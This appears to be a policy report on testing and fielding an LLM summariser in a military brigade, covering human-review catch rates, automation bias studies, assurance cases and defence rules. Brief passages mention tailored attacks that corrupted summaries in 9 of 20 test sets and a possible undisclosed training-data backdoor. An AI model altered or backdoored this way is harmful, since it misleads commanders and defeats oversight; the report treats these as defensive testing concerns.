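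Once a version is in service, officers can mark a sample of its pages each week, but this takes up their time and detects small changes slowly. If the rate of material errors doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, officers would need to mark about 170 pages for a roughly 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise, which would take twelve weeks even if they marked every page produced. Software can give earlier warning by tracking simpler signs, such as longer reports, unfamiliar place names or more refusals, though none of these proves that the summaries have got worse.

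Some changes trigger no retest and leave no sign in the records, such as duty officers gradually checking less or an enemy perfecting an attack in private. An expiry date on each piece of evidence forces a retest even when nothing seems to have changed. The brigade might let its security results expire after three months, because attackers adapt quickly, and its accuracy results after six months or at the next deployment. These periods are judgements, and no experiment has shown that they are right. Many retests will only confirm the earlier result. An expiry date may also fall during a battle, when nobody is free to run the retest, so the brigade should decide in advance what to do then. It could, for example, limit the page to routine matters until someone can run the retest.

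## Does human review make up for a model's errors?

Human review removes only the errors that the reviewer notices. When a model's error rate looks too high, a common reply is that a person checks every output. The Department of War says this of Agent Network, whose options all go to a commander for a decision. The brigade could say it too, since a duty officer reads each page before the commander does.

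### What a reviewer removes

The argument can be written as a formula:

errors that get through = outputs × model's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses.

Suppose an army issues the summariser to 100 headquarters, which together produce 200 summaries a day. At the 5 per cent error rate from the brigade's second trial, 10 of those summaries contain a material error. If the duty officers catch 60 per cent of the errors, 4 get through. If they catch 30 per cent, 7 get through. That drop in the catch rate lets through as many errors as a rise in the model's error rate from 5 to 8.75 per cent would if officers still caught 60 per cent.

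The share of errors that a reviewer misses has to be measured on the model's actual errors, because the reports that confuse an LLM may also confuse an officer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with an invented audit of 1,000 medical cases. The doctor is wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases, the model in 7.5 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.7 per cent if their errors were independent. When the model is wrong, the doctor is therefore wrong 20 per cent of the time (1.5 ÷ 7.5), about twice her overall rate. These figures describe her judgement before she sees the model's answer, which may sway her.

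The formula also leaves out the errors a reviewer can introduce by changing a line that was right. If officers spoil 1 per cent of the 190 good summaries, they add about 2 errors a day. That cancels a third of the benefit if they catch 6 of the 10 errors, and two-thirds if they catch 3.

### Why officers miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A duty officer reviewing a model's summary of reports might pass on a claim about a minefield that no report mentions, or fail to notice that the summary leaves one out.

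Fluent writing makes both mistakes more likely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that the smooth explanations accompanying an LLM's output make it more credible. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, notes that omissions are even harder to spot.

Reviewers are also limited by time. The duty officer has ten minutes to check a page that summarises forty reports. If each report takes a minute to read, she can read ten. If she picks them at random and only one report contains the missing fact, she has at most a 25 per cent chance of finding the omission, however careful she is.

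People also check less when errors are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A better model can therefore bring less improvement than its buyer expects. Suppose an update cuts the summariser's error rate from 5 to 3 per cent, but the officers check less carefully and the share of errors they catch falls from 60 to 30 per cent. The errors that get through would then rise from 4 to 4.2 a day.

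Workload has a similar effect. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Evidence on time pressure is more mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), with or without time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger when time was short.

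Some experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and good reason to hurry. Experts working in their own field showed much weaker bias or none, so trials with professionals are better evidence of how a duty officer would behave.

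### Experiments on a military task

The main earlier evidence is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each picture of an aircraft and decided whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

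People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, so very short training courses may have that effect. But these figures include people who switched to the right answer, so they do not measure how often people missed the AI's errors.

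Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8 per cent of cases and the public in 18 per cent. Cadets switched more often when the experimenters described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but this description made little difference to the public.

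This is encouraging, but it does not show that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were volunteers, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also could not measure omissions, which are the errors the duty officer is least likely to notice.

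Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds and the public in 45 per cent. Judging by the number of rounds they analysed, these figures seem to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they are weak evidence of distrust. Distrust can still be deadly, as when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in 2003, when errors in the Patriot missile's automated systems and crews' habit of relying on automatic settings contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

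### Doctors working with LLMs

None of the aircraft experiments used an LLM. The closest trials involved doctors, who, like the duty officer, have to judge fluent text about an uncertain situation.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered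 cases, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology doctors on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. But the published counts imply that the LLM alone was right 87.5 per cent of the time:

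| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLM right | 577 | 67 |
| LLM wrong | 31 | 61 |

Seen as reviewers, the doctors caught 31 of the LLM's 92 errors (34 per cent) but wrongly answered 67 questions that it had got right. Although the LLM helped the doctors, they finished with 128 errors, 36 more than the LLM made alone.

Sources made the doctors both better and worse at rejecting the LLM's wrong answers. Among doctors who had been right when the LLM was wrong, 23 of 25 kept their own answer if they thought none of the sources supported the LLM's answer. Only 8 of 23 kept theirs if they thought at least one source supported the LLM. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random. Still, the brigade wants every line of its summary to cite a report number, and an officer who sees a number may feel less need to open the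 report.

### When people and models do better together

Combining people with a model can beat either alone. Zöller and colleagues, cited by Amoei and colleagues, compared doctors and LLMs on 2,133 written cases and found that groups containing both gave the most accurate diagnoses. The doctors' errors differed more from the LLMs' errors than the LLMs' errors differed from each other. However, these groups pooled answers their members had given separately, whereas a duty officer starts from a finished page.

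Ordinary review can also work well. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. That is far better than the dermatologists did, probably because clinicians already know what such a note should contain. The duty officer did not see the bridge and may not have read the report about it, so would probably find errors harder to spot.

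In other trials, doctors worked better with an LLM but did not outperform the LLM alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had doctors consult an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with either method than with conventional reference sources, but neither method clearly beat the AI alone. The doctors' opinions also influenced the AI. Amoei and colleagues report that in 58 sampled cases, the model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it answered after the doctor, and 3 per cent when it answered first. An officer who tells the summariser what she expects may therefore get her own view back and mistake it for confirmation.

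Warnings can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three LLMs of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9. The brigade could add such a light to each line of its page, though an error that all the LLMs share would be marked green.

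The brigade could also have its officers spend their time on the pages most likely to be wrong. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when an AI was confident. The best policy was to accept the AI's confident answers automatically and send people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This works only if the model's confidence distinguishes correct pages from wrong ones, which the brigade would have to test. Few commanders would accept this policy for targets.

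### What British and American rules ask for

A UK Ministry of Defence directive recommends, but does not require, that a relevant expert make additional checks on AI output that supports important or risky decisions. It sets no minimum for how many errors the expert must catch, so a duty officer who skims the output could satisfy the recommendation. The directive does require teams to involve users in testing, including after software updates, and to show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them.

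The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but it does not define those levels in numbers. It covers only weapons, so software that only advises a commander can affect who gets attacked without falling under it. Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

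Reviewers' authority to refuse a target is of little use if they don't have time to examine it. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If all the review of Operation Epic Fury's first thousand targets took place within the same 24 hours, a single team would have had 86 seconds for each target, and ten teams sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes.

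More time would not help reviewers much with some advice. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) argue in *Integrators at war* that nobody can show that an AI's advice to start a war was wrong, because nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. The duty officer can at least compare the page with the reports.

### Testing the officer and the summariser together

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) states that verification and validation can and should include the human operator. For the brigade, that means measuring how many of the summariser's errors its officers catch under normal conditions.

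The testers need pages whose errors they already know. The second trial gave them 300, of which 15 contain a material error. If 20 officers who have not seen these pages review 60 each, with the usual ten minutes and access to the reports, each page will be read four times. That makes 1,200 readings, 60 of them of a page with an error. The testers should also plant some errors that the trial did not produce, such as a missing hospital, and report those results separately.

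Officers should not know how many pages contain errors, and the share should be close to the 5 per cent they would see in service. In both trials with planted errors, half the cases shown to doctors in the affected groups contained errors. People who keep finding errors may become more alert, so such trials could overstate the share of errors they would catch when a system is usually right.

Suppose these are the results:

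| What was on the page | Readings | Officer raised a doubt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A material omission | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Another material error | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| No material error | 1,140 | 57 | 5% |

The overall catch rate is 40 per cent (24 of 60), so 6 of the army's 10 daily errors would get through. The figure is based on only 15 different errors, so the true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower. The officers are good at spotting mistakes in the text but poor at spotting omissions, so software that lists the omitted reports would probably help them more than another lecture on automation bias.

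Across 200 summaries a day, the officers would raise about 4 justified doubts and 9 or 10 false alarms. Somebody has to spend time checking each doubt against the original reports, and officers who are usually wrong when they raise a doubt may stop raising them. The testers should also check whether officers' changes introduce errors into lines that were right.

Finally, the testers should give the same reports to officers who write summaries without the model. Suppose those officers take an hour a page and leave a material error on 4 per cent of pages. With a 40 per cent catch rate, the model's pages would have an error rate of 3 per cent after review, if the reviewers add no errors. Distinguishing those two rates reliably would take more than 5,000 pages in each group, so a practical trial could rule out only a large difference. The clearer gain is the 50 minutes saved on each page. The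 brigade could use 30 of those minutes for review, which would give the duty officer time to read all forty reports. It would then have to measure the catch rate again, because an officer who has 40 minutes may still stop after ten.

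## When is the evidence enough to field the system?

The brigade now has separate results on accuracy, security, human review and updates. To decide whether to use the summariser, the commander needs an argument that combines these results and makes clear what they don't establish.

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a way to build an assurance case. Most of them worked at CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. Every system has the same top claim, that it will achieve its intended outcomes within its declared scope, without unacceptable risk, for as long as it is in use. The project team splits this into smaller claims and decides before testing what evidence each one needs and who will review it. Testers and developers then assess and improve the system until the reviewers accept the case. After fielding, the team monitors the system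 and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes.

Joining the claims matters because separate offices can each approve a system that is unsafe as a whole. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that checks a robot's software for known weaknesses and a safety board that checks its mechanical parts. Neither checks whether a doctored sensor feed could make the robot move dangerously.

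The framework sets no acceptable level of performance or risk and prescribes no test methods. Two brigades could therefore follow it faithfully and accept error rates that differ by a factor of ten. That may be reasonable if their uses differ, but it means following the framework is not in itself evidence that a system is good enough to field.

### A case for one use

The brigade's top claim might be that, for the next six months of this deployment, the page is good enough for the commander's routine morning decisions, provided an officer opens the original reports before any decision about a route or a strike. Routine decisions include which battalion gets the repair team first.

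After the second trial, the rate of material errors could still be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per cent. Suppose the army lends the archives of three other brigades, and the testers mark 1,000 new summaries. They find material errors in 34, and the commander's 5 per cent limit allows up to 38. But 12 of the 34 are among the 100 summaries from busy periods. A single claim about the average would hide this, so the testers make two separate claims.

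| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Owner | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In quiet periods, fewer than 5 per cent of pages contain a material error | 22 errors in 900 pages | Most of the pages come from other brigades | Chief of staff | After six months or at the next deployment |
| In busy periods, a second officer who reads every report brings the rate below 5 per cent | 12 errors in 100 pages before the second reading | Nobody has measured what the second officer catches | Chief of staff | Not yet accepted |
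| The page very rarely omits a reported hospital near a possible target | No omissions in 1,000 sets written for the purpose | Real reports may be harder | Intelligence officer | After six months or at the next deployment |
| A corrupted page cannot by itself cause a wrong decision about a route or a strike | In an exercise, staff opened the original reports before 58 of 60 such decisions | Tailored attacks altered the page in 9 of 20 sets | Security officer | After three months |
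| The summariser cannot send messages or change files | The surrounding software blocked every harmful action that a test program tried | Testers may have missed a connection | Contractor | At any change to the software |
| Duty officers catch at least a quarter of material errors | They caught 24 of 60 | They caught only 10 of 40 omissions, and the trial used 15 different errors | Chief of staff | When half the officers have changed |
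| Nobody changes the model or prompt without a retest | The brigade runs a fixed version on its own computers | The supplier may stop supporting that version | Contractor | At each update |

The second row has no evidence for its main point. Until the testers measure what the second officer catches, the commander should approve the page for quiet periods only. This limit is awkward because staff want help most when they are busy, but leaving the row out of the assurance case would only hide the problem.

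The brigade's original claim in the fourth row was that an enemy could not alter the page. The attack results refuted that, so the brigade replaced it with a claim about the consequences of an alteration. The new claim depends on staff following the rule to open the original reports. They broke the rule twice in 60 decisions, and the true rate could be as high as 11 per cent. The same rule limits the harm from a backdoor in training data that the supplier will not disclose, so both protections fail if staff stop following it.

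The commander can also use some of these figures to estimate how often an error will reach her. In quiet periods the LLM makes a material error on 2.4 per cent of pages, and duty officers miss about 60 per cent of these, so about 1.5 per cent of the pages she receives contain an error, or roughly one page every five or six weeks. The estimate is rough because the catch rate comes from a small trial. Testing cannot determine whether that error rate is acceptable for deciding who gets the repair team, so she still has to judge that herself.

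The whole case expires as soon as any essential item in it expires. Here the security results expire after three months, so the case does too, even though its top claim covers six months.

### The same system proposing targets

Now suppose the operations staff notice that the page often mentions enemy launchers, and ask for a list of proposed targets at the bottom. The contractor could add it with one line in the prompt, but most of the assurance case would no longer hold.

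The accuracy claims are the first to fail if the LLM is used to propose targets, because the trials counted a page as correct even if it repeated a soldier's mistake. If the soldier took an ambulance for a launcher, the LLM would repeat the error and propose the ambulance as a target. To test target proposals, the testers need to know what was actually at each location, which the archive seldom shows. They also need far more cases. If the commander would accept at most one civilian site in 10,000 proposals, a trial would need about 30,000 independent cases without such an error.

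The hospital result doesn't apply to target lists either. It showed that when a report mentions a hospital, the LLM mentions it too. A target list must also exclude hospitals that no soldier reported, which requires other sources, such as a current list of protected sites.

The security claim depended on an officer reading the original reports before any strike. If staff keep doing that for every proposed target, the list saves them little work. If they stop, nothing in the case prevents a successful attack from putting a false target in front of the commander. The measured catch rate does not apply here, because it came from officers checking a page against reports, and checking a target against imagery is a different task. The testers would have to measure how well officers do that task at the rate targets would arrive.

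Two claims still mostly hold. The software blocks messages and file changes, and the brigade controls the LLM's version, though it needs a new set of test cases for updates. These claims depend less on what the LLM writes because they concern how the brigade connects and manages it.

The brigade could support a narrower use than proposing targets. The page might list every reported launcher with its report number, and analysts would then investigate each one using other sources. Testers could check the list against the reports, and no one would treat an entry as a recommendation to strike.

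### What British rules require

Under its 2024 directive, JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence gives every use of AI a risk rating that determines who can approve the project. If the risk is minor or moderate, the service or other large organisation that owns the project can approve it or delegate the decision. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves large investments. Severe and critical risks go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, one of its most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A cheap project may therefore need a minister's approval if its ethical risk is high enough.

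The summariser might count as moderate, though its team would have to justify that. A version that proposes targets would probably rate much higher. The ministry also gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", which broadly means the use of physical force.

The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place and working as intended, so evidence about the controls matters even before anyone approves the system. A team that assumes duty officers catch 90 per cent of errors will give a lower rating than one that has measured 40 per cent, and so may send the decision to a less senior person.

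The ministry requires teams to provide evidence of performance, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Teams must also consider whether the system should stop safely or keep working in a reduced way when it meets conditions outside its domain, including those an enemy creates. The directive gives no figures for acceptable error rates or confidence. That is sensible for a policy that covers both office software and weapons, but it means the team and whoever approves its work must choose the figures that are hardest to set.

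Two provisions can stop a project. The first requires teams to halt deployment if severe harm is occurring, significant negative impacts are imminent or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risk. The second bars teams from adopting AI at all if the uncertainty about assurance itself is too great.

The second provision is hard to apply because the ministry has no list of prohibited systems. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system does its job. It accepts that some ideas may be impossible to deliver safely, but thinks it much more likely that a team could make a given idea work by following the process. The team trying to build a system is therefore often the first that has to recognise that its use can't be assured. Sending higher risks to more senior officials helps, provided the risks are rated honestly.

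### What American and European rules require

American rules for operational testing set strict requirements for evidence, but they don't cover foundation models such as the summariser's LLM. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers AI-enabled systems and focuses on those that learn from labelled examples. Testers must hold back an independent dataset that developers never see and that includes conditions absent from the training data. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data, plan how to monitor the system after fielding and state what would trigger another test.

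The department excluded generative AI from these requirements until test procedures for it mature. If the brigade's vehicle classifier were an American programme that the manual covered, it would have to meet all the requirements. The summariser is harder to test but would be exempt. Even without the exclusion, a closed LLM would fail the requirement for access to training data.

CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a generative AI toolkit for project leaders that adds 33 tools to its predecessor. A screening guide helps them decide at the start whether generative AI suits the job. This could be the most useful part, because they may find that ordinary software can do the job, such as copying load limits from a form, before anyone buys an LLM. But CDAO describes the toolkit as a technical resource for a federated approach, in which different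 parts of the department govern their own projects, and completing it is evidence only that a project followed the process.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined where the American rules would guide a team's decisions. They traced an imaginary targeting system through the planning stage of the Pentagon's process for buying software, then did the same for an ordinary flight-planning program as a comparison. The existing guidance was generally sufficient for the flight-planning program.

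For the targeting system, the guidance on testing was rated explicit, but only because the assessment included CDAO's supplementary advice, which a programme office might overlook. Guidance in four other areas was rated partial. For data and for tracing each release back to its components, the rules did not specify what the planning documents must contain. For human oversight and for managing the system after fielding, the rules lacked a decision point or a trigger for action. A team could therefore describe in detail how officers will review targets without ever having to decide whether a poor catch rate should stop the project. One analyst made all the ratings, and another might have rated some areas differently.

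Rules also need people to enforce them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. GAO found that the operational test office is short of staff too. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry point out that it named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. In May, the Pentagon had increased the number of advanced AI suppliers it authorises on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without expanding its evaluation capacity to match.

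The European Defence Agency's 2025 work on trustworthy AI advises its member states to include the human operator in testing. Doing so would produce real evidence, like that from the brigade's trial of duty officers. But each national ministry decides whether to follow the advice and what result would be good enough.

### Should armed forces bar what they cannot prove?

One view is that a military should not use AI for a task until someone has shown that it is reliable enough. Britain takes this position for some applications by banning unassurable uses, and Anthropic took it when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in lethal autonomous warfare. The argument is strongest where an error kills people, because nobody can correct the error afterwards. Headquarters that use the same LLM also share its flaws, which an enemy can exploit.

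The opposing view is that people make mistakes too, so the system should be compared with whatever it replaces. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts this argument in cases such as software that plans vehicle routes. It adds that some systems can tolerate individual wrong outputs if the overall result is acceptable, and that refusing to allow for this could waste the benefits of AI. A strict demand for proof would also hold the summariser to a standard that the staff officers whose work it replaces never had to meet, and it would rule out many other systems, because no practical trial can prove that a complex system almost never fails.

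Delay also has drawbacks. An exhausted duty officer cannot use a summariser that is still in the laboratory, and sometimes the only alternative to an imperfect summary is none. In Fortune (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, described using AI to draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take staff 200. By 2020 the department owed Congress about 1,400 reports a year. If AI saved as much time on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or the full-time work of about 150 people.

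But Michael compared hours, and the case for replacing people also needs a comparison of errors. Most of the LLM benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed don't compare the models' errors with people's, and neither does Scale AI's planning test. The US Air Force did measure people in its planning trials, and fewer than half of their plans were good enough. That result is a reason to measure how well people perform before assuming that their method is safe or claiming that a system beats it.

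Even a measured baseline can mislead if the new system does more work than the old one. Suppose a staff proposes 100 targets a day, of which 2 per cent are wrong. A system that halves the error rate to 1 per cent but proposes 1,000 targets a day would send the commander 10 wrong targets a day instead of 2. Its supporters could reply that the extra strikes also destroy more launchers and so save lives. That is a serious argument for striking more, but a lower error rate per target cannot settle whether to do so.

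The UK Ministry of Defence lets teams aim for performance that is "globally at least equivalent" to existing targets where those targets are still acceptable. A summariser that made fewer errors overall but missed more hospitals might meet that standard, so the brigade should keep its separate limit on the worst errors.

A commander can estimate the harm from delay. Suppose staff who write the page by hand leave a material error on 4 per cent of pages. The commander thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the summariser's rate after review is 2 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it is 10 per cent. If she fields it at once, she can expect about 26 pages with a material error over a year of 720 pages. If staff instead write by hand for one more month while the testers find out which rate is right, and she then uses the better method, she can expect about 18.

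The month's delay adds only 1.2 errors if the summariser is good, and takes about 50 hours of officers' time. Waiting produces fewer errors on average if she thinks the chance of the bad rate is above about 3 per cent. This calculation assumes that the test gives a clear answer and that, without it, nobody would notice the bad rate during the year. Close monitoring in service would weaken the case for waiting.

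Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove many of its old barriers to AI, but argue that rushing evaluation before fielding defeats the purpose. If nobody has mapped how a model fails, its users learn not to trust it, and they work around it in the field.

For the summariser, comparison with people is the better guide because staff can correct most of its errors, an officer checks the original reports before the gravest decisions, and the brigade can test the summariser and people on the same reports. For target proposals, the ministry should ban the LLM until testers can measure errors against what was really on the ground, because a wrong strike is irreversible and the human baseline is unknown. The ban should apply only to this use of the LLM, and the ministry should lift it if the evidence arrives.

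### Questions to answer before fielding

The same questions apply to a travel-form assistant and a planning agent, although a few hours' work may answer them for the first.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for, and where does that use end? | A written scope, with software to enforce the limits where possible | Users can give it consequential tasks that nobody has tested |
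| Which errors matter, and how many are tolerable? | Definitions and limits from the person who will act on the output, set before testing | The team chose the limits after seeing the results |
| Does it stay within those limits on real inputs? | A marked trial on unseen inputs from service, with hard conditions reported separately | The plausible error rate exceeds the limit in conditions where staff will use it |
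| How often does it make the worst errors? | A large test written around those errors | No feasible test can support the limit, and no later step would catch the error |
| What could an enemy make it do? | Repeated attacks tailored to the system, and a test of the software that limits its actions | One successful attack could cause irreversible harm without passing another check |
| What do human reviewers catch? | A trial with known errors, ordinary staff and the usual time | The case depends on review that nobody has measured |
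| What does the supplier leave undisclosed? | A list of the gaps, with the brigade's own tests and controls for each | A gap could hide serious harm that no control would contain |
| Does it behave in service as it did in tests? | Records from limited service, compared with the trial | Behaviour differs in a way that matters and nobody can explain |
| What will change, and who will retest it? | A fixed version, a list of triggers, regression tests and expiry dates | Someone can change the system without the user's knowledge |
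| Is it better than what it replaces? | Both methods tested on the same inputs, with kinds of error and expected volume compared | It makes more of the errors that matter most, or the comparison is missing and errors are irreversible |
| Who accepts the remaining risk, and can they stop the system? | A named owner, approval at the right level and a rehearsed fallback | Nobody owns a serious doubt, or staff can no longer do the job without the system |
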